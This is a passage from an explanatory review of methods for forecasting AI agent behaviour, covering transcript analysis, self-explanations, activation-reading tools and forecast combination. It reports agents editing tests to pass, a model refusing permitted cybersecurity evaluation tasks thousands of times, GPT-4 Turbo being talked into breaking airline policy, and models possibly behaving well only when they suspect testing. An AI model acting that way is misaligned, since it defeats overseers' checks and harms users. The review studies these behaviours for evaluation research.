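The plain tabular model was only about two points better than direct prompting at predicting whether an agent would accept or reject an offer, and adding the hidden states gained another four or five points. Direct prompting was bad at predicting the size of the next offer, and in bargaining it did worse than guessing the average offer every time. Adding the hidden states reduced the typical error on a $10,000 split from $552 to $473, but made almost no difference in negotiation, where the previous offers already predicted the next one well.

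The comparison was uneven by Grove and Meehl's standards, because the tabular models had thousands of decisions by other agents and Gemini had none. This difference matters most when the agent is new. In negotiation, with no earlier games from the agent, Gemini's forecasts were no better than chance (AUC 0.49), while the best version of the tabular model reached 0.81 because it could draw on data about how agents in general respond to a good or bad price. The gap narrowed considerably as Gemini was given more games, but nobody tested whether adding a summary of other agents' behaviour to the prompt would have narrowed it further.

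Gemini 2.5 Flash was also far from the strongest model available by 2026, and in the main test the researchers didn't let it reason before answering. They did allow reasoning in a pilot with five agents per game. Given 16 earlier games, reasoning raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.81 in bargaining but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64 in negotiation. The extended tabular model scored higher in both, at 0.88 and 0.75, though five agents are too few for firm conclusions.

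The small language model Gemma-2-2B was poor at estimating whether the agent would accept. Its estimates had an AUC of 0.55 in bargaining and 0.40 in negotiation, where they tended to be higher when the agent went on to refuse. Yet adding the model's hidden state improved the tabular model in both games, so the hidden state evidently contained useful information that the model couldn't turn into a good forecast. Dawes similarly thought that human experts were better at choosing predictors than at combining them into a forecast. But engineers can read an expert's list of predictors, whereas they can't tell what information a hidden state contains by looking at its numbers.

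The individual agent's record contributed more in bargaining than in negotiation. When the researchers removed the column that identified the agent, the AUC of the model with Gemma's hidden states fell from 0.831 to 0.779 in bargaining and from 0.826 to 0.817 in negotiation. It seems that whether an agent accepts a price depends mainly on the price, while bargaining styles differ more between agents.

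Some forecasters try to predict how a new agent will perform without using any of its runs. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) leaves out each of 100 models in turn and predicts its success rate from the models most similar to it. It compares several ways of choosing the similar models, such as by size, model family or position on a map of likely behaviour. This is the old problem of choosing a reference class, where each case is a whole model.

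### What pass rates leave out

The forecasts so far all had a clear target that someone had already decided to measure. Much of the value of reading logs comes earlier, before engineers know what to measure.

The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed language models working on 71 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Every model had ten attempts per task. The usual summary is the pass rate, here the share of tasks a model solved at least once. The newest model from each of the two developers had a pass rate of 55%.

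AISI's researchers read some of the failed attempts on ten tasks and noted anything strange. They then checked how common each oddity was, using counts, keyword searches and a language model that labelled individual messages. Around 30% of one model's transcripts were about 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually typed this into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These attempts counted as failures in the pass rate, though the model hadn't tried to solve the task.

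Other models gave up more gradually. They wrote increasingly long messages, called their tools less, and asked for help or declared the task impossible. One addressed its reader as "My dearest friend" before explaining that it couldn't go on. Some problems came from the set-up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had set reasoning to "high" for all the reasoning models, but two of them hardly used it. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a summary of the review, adds that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they had been instructed to call one every turn.

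*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* applies the same approach to τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers started with the tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which better agents did worse. Language models then judged whether each run should have passed, and the researchers checked the tasks by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an answer marked as correct that broke the airline's policy. On average, agents succeeded five times out of five on 20.8% of all the tasks, and on 40.0% of the tasks left after the faulty ones were removed.

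They also looked for runs in which a customer talked the agent into breaking the airline's policy, for example by giving an undeserved refund. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar success rates, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The benchmark's scores did not show this difference. Once the researchers had defined the behaviour, they could count it and get an ordinary base rate, though a rough one because it covers only 13 tasks.

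Labels of this kind need checking, because language models make mistakes when labelling transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary* recommends comparing the model's labels with people's on transcripts that nobody used to write the labelling instructions. AISI didn't do this for its message labels, and says it accepted them as accurate to keep the account readable. Its evidence for the refusals is stronger, since a keyword search found them too.

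### Diagnosing the last run and forecasting the next

Whether reviews like these also improve forecasts depends on what will change before the next run.

In the airline benchmark, for example, the two averages imply that agents succeeded five times out of five on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. The best forecast for a rerun of the same 50 tasks is still about 21%, because the faulty tasks will still be there. The corrected figure of 40% is a better forecast only if somebody fixes or removes them. Likewise, the model that refused in 30% of its attempts would probably refuse as often again in the same set-up. Knowing about the refusals helps with forecasting when the engineers change the prompt, or when they want to know what the model could do for a user who got past the refusals.

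Suppose the coding agent edits the tests in 10 of 100 runs, and someone reviewing the logs finds that it refused to start in another 30 because of a badly worded prompt. The forecast for the next run is 10% as long as the prompt stays the same. If the engineers fix the prompt, the 30 refusals no longer belong in the reference class, and the forecast rises to 10 in 70, or about 14%. This assumes that the agent will edit the tests as often in the tasks it used to refuse as in the others, which might be false if it was refusing the tasks with the most suspicious code. The engineers would have to run the agent with the new prompt to find out.

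A diagnosis can be correct for a past run but useless as a warning. Someone reading a complete transcript of a failure knows how it ended and will notice whatever seems to lead up to it. AISI found that long messages and fewer tool calls went together in ten tasks that no model solved. To test whether long messages predict failure, the engineers would have to cut each transcript off at, say, the hundredth message, record whether the agent had started to write at length, and compare the later failure rates of agents that had and agents that hadn't. They would need to include successful runs and compare attempts at the same task, because hard tasks probably produce both long messages and failures.

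*Log analysis is necessary* makes a stronger claim, that patterns in logs help predict how agents will behave in real use. GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to give in to persistent customers is a plausible example, and the paper concludes that such agents would probably fail badly in deployment. But its evidence comes from simulated customers in a benchmark, not from deployment. A test of the forecast would compare how often agents give in to simulated customers with how often they give in to real ones.

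Such a test would be easy to set up for the coding agent. The engineers could have people read a set of logs and write down forecasts for the next hundred runs, have a language model do the same, and fit a regression to features coded from those logs. All three methods would use the same information, and the base rate would serve as a fourth forecast. The test would take a few days of reading and provide the comparison with human readers that the literature lacks.

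## Whether explanations help an observer predict a model

Engineers can ask a coding agent why it did something. Suppose the agent fixed a program without editing the tests, and says it left them alone because the prompt told it to. If that was the real reason, the agent should be more likely to edit the tests without that instruction. An engineer can use the explanation to make this prediction, then check it by rerunning the agent with the instruction removed.

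The simulatability test measures how much an explanation of a model's behaviour helps observers predict its output, by comparing their accuracy with and without the explanation. Running the test doesn't require knowing the true cause of the behaviour, so a false explanation can pass if it leads observers to the right predictions.

The test has two versions. In forward simulation, observers study examples of the model's behaviour and then predict its output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input and the model's output, then predict its output on an altered version of that input. For the coding agent, forward simulation would mean predicting what it will do with next week's bugs, and counterfactual simulation would mean predicting what it would have done with yesterday's bug if the prompt had been different.

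### Early studies with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with about 30 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. The models were small neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks couldn't explain their own outputs, so five algorithms generated the explanations. One, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the network's outputs on inputs similar to the one it is explaining, and lists the features with the most weight. Another shows the user a "prototype", a known case that the network treats as similar.

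In some earlier studies, the explanation had given away the network's answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this in the forward test by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. They also chose equal numbers of cases that the network got right and wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer themselves.

Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons across 2,166 responses, and two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%, and prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactuals by 9.5 points from about 63%. The other results were inconclusive, with margins of error of roughly 8 to 13 points either way. About one of the 20 comparisons would have passed the usual significance test by chance even if no explanation had helped.

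In one of their failures, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained this by the presence of the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants predict the new rating. The network switched to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions were right. The coding agent's explanation has the same gap. Even if the instruction was enough to stop the agent from editing the tests, the agent might have left them alone without it.

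Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's decision. These ratings didn't predict whether participants would get the counterfactual right. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated but produced no clear improvement in accuracy.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people more freedom to experiment. Their 173 crowd workers studied classifiers that labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. During training, participants could rewrite a review and watch the classifier's confidence change, while highlighting showed which words mattered most. They then had to predict the classifier's labels without seeing explanations, and rewrite reviews to lower its confidence.

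Explanations didn't clearly improve anyone's predictions. For the more complex classifier, BERT, participants were right 57% of the time without explanations and 56% to 61% with them. But participants who had seen explanations listing words associated with genuine and fake reviews were better at changing BERT's output. They reversed its label on 32% of test reviews, compared with 12% for those who had seen no explanations.

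Those word lists came from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. The linear model matched 88% of BERT's labels on a large collection of other reviews, though that figure may include reviews it was trained on. Even so, this simple track-record model probably predicted BERT far better than people who had studied the model's most important words. Dawes would have expected this, because people who know which words matter can decide what to delete, but to predict the label they must weigh all the words together.

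### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary English, which should be easier to use than a list of weights. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a related question. They then did the same while also seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

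Participants' accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Like Oskamp's readers of the Kidd case, they became much more confident but hardly more accurate. They always saw the explanation in the second round, so some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question twice.

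The sample is too small to show whether the explanations helped. The margin of error on the overall difference is several percentage points either way, so they may also have lowered accuracy slightly. Each of the seven kinds of follow-up question had only 100 predictions. Accuracy rose most, from 0.76 to 0.82 (six predictions), when the follow-up added background facts to the original question, and fell from 0.56 to 0.54 (two predictions) when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up.

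According to the participants' written reasons, explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, after GPT-4 explained that certain programmes offer free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, one participant inferred that it would not consider lunch guaranteed for everyone. Explanations added little when the follow-up was almost the same as the original question, because people already expected the same answer. They also didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. In one case, GPT-4 had said that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and the participant couldn't tell whether this would still hold under the new conditions.

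Hong and Roth found that a persuasive but irrelevant detail in an explanation could lead people to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 0.3 and the stronger one's by about 0.15, many times the gain for people. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the language models could decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 0.405 on one kind of yes-or-no question, which is worse than chance, so it had probably declined to answer many times. Under this scoring, an explanation would look useful even if it only made a forecaster more willing to answer. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons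 for this reason. On the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for a human observer.

### Measuring the gain against the room for improvement

The largest study of self-explanations used only language models as observers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models yes-or-no questions about short descriptions of cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each model answered and explained its answer, and five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Most of the cases came from real datasets, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as the employee's education and years at the company.

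A five-point gain means more when observers were already right 90% of the time than when they were right 50% of the time. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the observers' accuracy without and with the explanation, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

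For GPT-5.2, the observers were right 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.50, so

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{0.8205-0.7250}{1-0.7250}=\frac{0.0955}{0.2750}\approx 0.347.$$

On balance, the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. An NSG of 1 would mean observers made no errors when given the explanations, and a negative value would mean the explanations made their predictions worse.

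All 18 models' explanations helped observers on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% after normalisation (NSG). The smallest models' explanations helped least, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had a lower NSG than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimate that an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that actual observers reached using its explanations.

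The results varied widely by topic. The average NSG was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted that model's answers better without its explanations.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that, with equal numbers at stake, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. An observer who believed this would expect it to drive on again if the men and women changed places, but when they did, it swerved and hit the men.

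Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened for roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model. The label is somewhat too strong, because it can also apply when the observers were wrong without the explanation, perhaps because the case was hard to predict.

### How much comes from self-knowledge

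A model's explanation might help an observer because it draws on information the model has about its own decision, or because any sensible account of the case helps the observer see which features matter. To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for the three best models in each family.

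| Model family | Its own explanations | Explanations by other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But explanations written by other models gave about 90% of the benefit, even though those models had no access to the reasoning of the model they were explaining. An engineer could apparently get most of the benefit of an agent's own explanation by asking a different model why the agent might have acted as it did.

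Another result suggests that explanations partly correct observers' tendency to expect the model's answer to change too often between two similar cases. When the model gave the same answer to both, observers without explanations predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Telling observers how often answers change between such cases might have achieved some of the same improvement.

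Observers that were more accurate without explanations also gained less from them. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini was more accurate without explanations than Qwen was with them, though Mayne and colleagues tested Gemini on fewer pairs.

Seeing a Qwen model's full reasoning, which averaged 722 words, helped the observers less than seeing its explanation, which averaged 135. The reasoning may still contain useful information that readers miss, since the forecaster that Levy and colleagues trained made good use of such text to predict whether a model would repeat its answer.

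### Finding causes by editing prompts

In Mayne's datasets, every case has the same short list of features. In ordinary use, anything in a long prompt might have caused the behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for such causes by experiment:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
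2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags surprising behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour in a single response.
3. Opus edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways to test possible causes, with 30 new responses for each edit. Another language model applies the same yes-or-no question to all of them.
4. A judge, again a language model, checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

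In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the names were evidently the cause.

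Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a forecasting test. They gave a language model the original transcript, the usual rate of the behaviour and a description of one edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was "yes" if the rate had changed by at least 50 points and "no" if it had changed by at most 15. They left out edits with effects in between. The correct answers come from measured rates, so they don't depend on whether Opus explained the behaviour correctly.

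Claude Opus 4.8 did well at this when given only the transcript, with an AUC of 0.814 on 1,294 edits for Gemma. The test was probably easier than predicting the effect of an arbitrary edit, because it excluded edits with middling effects and behaviours without a clear cause.

### Tools that read a model's activations

Karvonen and colleagues then gave the observer tools that read activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in a short passage of text. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few labelled features. The table gives the AUC for three observers.

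| Observer | Transcript alone | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any observer's forecasts, and two of them made Gemini's considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when they tested a second target model, when they varied the number of tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts.

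Each tool changed Opus's yes-or-no prediction for about 8% to 16% of the edits, so Opus wasn't ignoring them. The problem was that the tools described the feature an edit changed and the behaviour it might affect, both of which Opus could usually see in the transcript already. They almost never described how the two were connected. The natural-language autoencoder did so for only 3 of 479 edits that had changed the behaviour.

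The tools also made Opus more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. In one example, a user asked what goals people on the streaming site Twitch set for themselves, and Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool. From the transcript alone, Opus gave a 56% chance that changing the default would affect this behaviour. The autoencoder's output was about famous streamers, which suggested that Gemma had picked a well-known name, and Opus lowered its forecast to 32%. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

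Similar tools have helped in "auditing games", where researchers fine-tune a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and investigators try to find it. The secret stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is a visible part of the prompt, and the difficulty is recognising it as the cause.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no practical need to forecast an edit's effect, since anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They use the task as a proxy for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but never wrote this down. The observers could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would be nearly the same as running the experiment. Nobody knows the best score that a perfect tool would allow, and tools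 that examine a network's weights or circuits might do better than those that read activations.

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour might leave clearer traces. Anthropic, where three of the four authors work, uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Most of the case studies in those reports don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell what the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive evidence.

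The tools might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested such an explanation. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. For every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but an engineer would lose little by asking a language model for hypotheses first.

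### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict from their own transcripts whether a given edit would change their behaviour, using about 37,000 examples for the smaller model and 40,000 for the larger. Both improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUC on new investigations. This held even for transcripts from a different source, in which an automated tester put the models through scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour.

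The training also carried over to cases where a user had hinted at the answer. In one set, users described a personal conflict, asked whether they were in the wrong, and gave their own opinion. Each model had to predict whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. Before training, the smaller model answered "yes" every time. After training, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't.

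The larger model made the opposite error. Even after training, it identified only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, with no false alarms. Its AUC was much better than its yes-or-no accuracy, so it could rank the cases, but its threshold for "yes" was far too high. Engineers could correct this by checking its scores against known outcomes, as with the reader's overconfident forecasts of test edits.

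Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to predict itself better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen's behaviour, then trained both on data about Llama's. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. This seems to conflict with the advantage Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations, but that advantage was small, and the models they compared had no such training. An earlier study with the same pair of models found a self-knowledge advantage in a narrower task, so the effect may depend on the test. In either case, outside models can learn most of what is useful for forecasting.

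Training the models to write explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The new explanations helped weak observers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong.

Models can also be wrong about how they will act in a role. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) asked language models how particular characters would behave in the Trust Game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who can return some of it. The models then played those characters. The models' stated beliefs were often plausible but did not consistently match how they played, either for individual characters or across the whole group. An observer who used the stated beliefs as forecasts would have made systematic errors.

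### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because the studies used different kinds of observer. The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from studies in which language models made the predictions. When Hong and Roth gave people and language models the same kinds of explanation, people's predictions improved far less. Engineers who read their agent's explanations themselves therefore shouldn't expect their errors to fall by a third, as those of Mayne's observers did.

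How much an explanation helps also depends on the test cases. In Mayne's study, an observer had to work out which of perhaps ten features the model cared about, and an explanation that singled out two or three of them helped. The benefit shrank as the two cases differed in more features. In CHIVE, the question already names the feature and the observer has to judge whether it matters, so a tool that only points to the same feature adds nothing. For the coding agent, an explanation that mentions the instruction is useful to an engineer who hadn't thought of it, but much less useful to one who is already wondering whether to delete it.

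The baselines differ too. The activation-reading tools had to improve on a strong language model that had read the whole transcript. In Mayne's study, most of the observers were weaker, and without the explanation they saw only the original case and a one-word answer. The tools might have helped more if the observers had been weaker, and Mayne's explanations would probably have helped stronger observers less.

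None of these baselines is a track-record model fitted to the target's earlier answers. Mayne's datasets would suit such a model well, because each case is already a row of features. A researcher could fit a logistic regression to a few hundred of GPT-5.2's answers about employees and test whether it predicts new answers more accurately than observers with explanations, who averaged 82% across all the datasets. If it does, the researcher could then test whether adding the explanations improves it further.

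## Combining a base rate with an interpretation

Engineers who have both a base rate and an interpretation of their coding agent can average the two forecasts, or they can start from the base rate and adjust it when they have a specific reason. They can also record the interpretation as a feature, such as "the reader found this run alarming", and fit a model to estimate how much weight to give it. The best choice depends mainly on whether the two methods make the same mistakes and on how many past outcomes the engineers have data on.

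### Averaging the two forecasts

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the typical sizes of the two methods' errors (the square roots of their mean squared errors). Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors, measured around zero so that a shared bias counts too. The mean squared error of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}.$$

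If the two methods are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts halves the mean squared error when their errors are uncorrelated and leaves it unchanged when they are perfectly correlated. If one method is worse, the average beats the better method only if the worse method's root mean squared error is less than $\sqrt{\rho^2+3}-\rho$ times the better method's, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors.

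| Correlation between errors | Averaging helps if the worse method's typical error is less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the better method's |
| 0.5 | 1.30 times |
| 0.8 | 1.11 times |

In the earlier example of 100 runs, the base rate (10% for every run) had a Brier score of 0.09, while the reader (80% for the 20 alarming runs, 5% for the rest) scored 0.145. The reader's typical error was 1.27 times as large. The two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.59, partly because both gave a low probability to the five edits in runs that looked harmless. At that correlation, averaging beats the base rate only if the ratio of typical errors is below a limit of 1.24, so here it does slightly worse. The averaged forecasts are 45% for the alarming runs and 7.5% for the rest, and their Brier score is 0.0925.

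Reducing the reader's weight to 22.5% and giving the base rate the other 77.5% would fix this, lowering the score to 0.085. But that weight comes from the outcomes of the same 100 runs, and engineers who estimate it from a short record may get it badly wrong.

Economists have repeatedly found that a plain average of forecasts beats an average with weights carefully estimated from past errors, and they call this the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes one explanation. The ideal weights depend on the size and correlation of the errors, which forecasters have to estimate, and the estimated weights can end up further from the ideal than equal weights are. A review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), adds that the possible gain over equal weights is often too small to make up for this estimation error. Dawes's equal weights did well against regression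 for much the same reason.

The best-known evidence for averaging a person's forecast with a formula's comes from *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990). Blattberg and Hoch combined managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business forecasting situations. The combination beat both the manager and the model in all five, and on average raised $R^2$ by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. They proposed the rule "50% model + 50% manager", but the 0.09 comes from cross-validated models, and a plain average may not give the same gain.

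The rule assumes that the manager and the model forecast independently. If the engineer who reads the transcripts has already seen the base rate, their forecast will probably stay close to it, and averaging will only shrink the adjustment they made. If both have forecast enough of the same cases, a model can estimate the correlation between their forecasts. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* does this for people and language models before combining their answers.

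Averaging also works badly when only one of the two forecasts takes account of a decisive fact. If somebody has made the test folder read-only, the right forecast is close to zero, but averaging it with the base rate gives 5%.

### Adjusting for a stated reason

A read-only folder is a broken-leg case, so it makes sense to start from the base rate and adjust it. The adjustment should be large enough to matter without overshooting. Under the Brier score, moving a set of forecasts from $a$ to $b$ helps only if the action then occurs at a rate closer to $b$ than to $a$. Suppose the engineers raise 15 forecasts from 10% to 40%. This improves their score only if test edits occur in more than 25% of those runs, so four runs with edits would be enough and three would not.

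Companies routinely make this kind of adjustment when they forecast sales. Software produces a statistical forecast for each product, and planners change it if they know about, say, a coming promotion. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) examined more than 12,000 such adjustments at three manufacturers and a retailer. Their main result was that planners who lowered a forecast were much more likely to improve it than planners who raised one. The published version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), reports the same result.

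Fildes and colleagues also tested ways of correcting the planners' forecasts. They used roughly the first 80% of the data to estimate weights for the statistical forecast and the planner's adjustment, with separate weights for upward and downward adjustments. They then applied these weights to the remaining, later cases. The table gives the average percentage error on those cases.

| Adjustments | Statistical forecast | After adjustment | Half the adjustment | Fitted weights |
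|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

Blattberg and Hoch's rule, "half the adjustment", averages the statistical forecast with the planner's. The planners had seen the statistical forecast first, so averaging halved every change they made to it. This limited the damage from upward adjustments but lost much of the benefit of downward ones. Fitted weights did better because they could differ for upward and downward adjustments.

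In the full data, upward adjustments by the manufacturers' planners reduced the median error from 20.2% to 17.6% but increased the mean error from 29.1% to 39.6%, mostly because of a small number of very large mistakes. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism about sales. People who forecast an AI agent's misbehaviour may err in the other direction, or in no consistent direction, so engineers would have to measure their own bias.

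Bigger adjustments were more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the median amount, sales exceeded the statistical forecast 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. Fildes and colleagues take the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable the planner thought the information was. Banning small adjustments, however, didn't improve accuracy on the later data. Small upward changes do little damage, and small downward ones mostly helped.

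Two features of the retailer make its results harder to interpret. Its planners often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock, so some of their "forecasts" were really stocking decisions. An engineer who writes down 60% because they want someone to watch a run is making the same mistake. The retailer's software was also so poor that assuming each week's sales would equal the previous week's was more accurate than either the statistical forecast or the adjusted one. A base rate that bad should be replaced rather than adjusted.

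Economic forecasters have a somewhat better record. *Man vs. Model* (1990) compared macroeconomic forecasts before and after experts adjusted them, and found the adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions. Both this study and Fildes and colleagues' concern totals, such as a week's sales, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting what one agent will do.

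### Recalibrating the reader

If the same kind of judgement recurs, the engineers can measure how much to adjust it instead of guessing. They can record the judgement for every run, wait for the outcomes, and use the observed rate for each judgement as the forecast. For the 100 runs, this replaces the reader's 80% with 25% and 5% with 6.25%, which lowered the Brier score to 0.084.

This is already a fitted model with one feature, the reader's alarm. In a logistic regression, the alarm would get a coefficient of about 1.6, so it multiplies the odds of a test edit by 5. Based on the reader's own numbers, it would multiply them by 76.

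In practice, the engineers would estimate the two rates from one batch of runs and apply them to a later one, so the result depends on how typical the first batch was. Suppose 7 of the 20 alarming runs in the first batch contained an edit, and 4 of the other 80 did. The engineers would then forecast 35% and 5% for the next batch, and score 0.0865 if it matched the original example. If 10 of the 20 alarming runs had contained an edit instead, they would forecast 50% and 5% and score 0.097, which is worse than forecasting the base rate for every run.

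Forecasters who get the 6.25% right can forecast anywhere from about 8% to 42% for alarming runs and still beat the base rate. If the true rate is 25% and the runs are independent, a batch with 20 alarming runs would give a figure in that range about 93% of the time. But the improvement is small even when everything goes well, and it disappears if the agent or the reader changes between batches.

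Adding other features to the model shows what the reader contributes beyond them. The alarm may mostly occur on large programs, where the agent edits more tests anyway. If so, its coefficient will shrink toward zero once the model includes program size, and the engineers can skip the reading.

### Adding theory to a fitted model

The most thorough tests of interpretation as a feature come from research on how people choose between lotteries. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) combines a psychological theory called BEAST with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. According to BEAST, people respond to the average value of each lottery but also imagine a few possible outcomes and compare them. The combined model, BEAST-GB, takes as input the prizes and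 probabilities, features derived from the theory (such as how often one lottery would pay more than the other), and BEAST's own forecast.

It won a prediction competition with 20 entries. Entrants received data on 210 choice tasks and forecast how often people would pick each option in 60 new ones. The organisers drew the new tasks and collected the data several months after announcing the competition, so nobody could have fitted a model to them in advance. The winners and the organisers later wrote the paper together.

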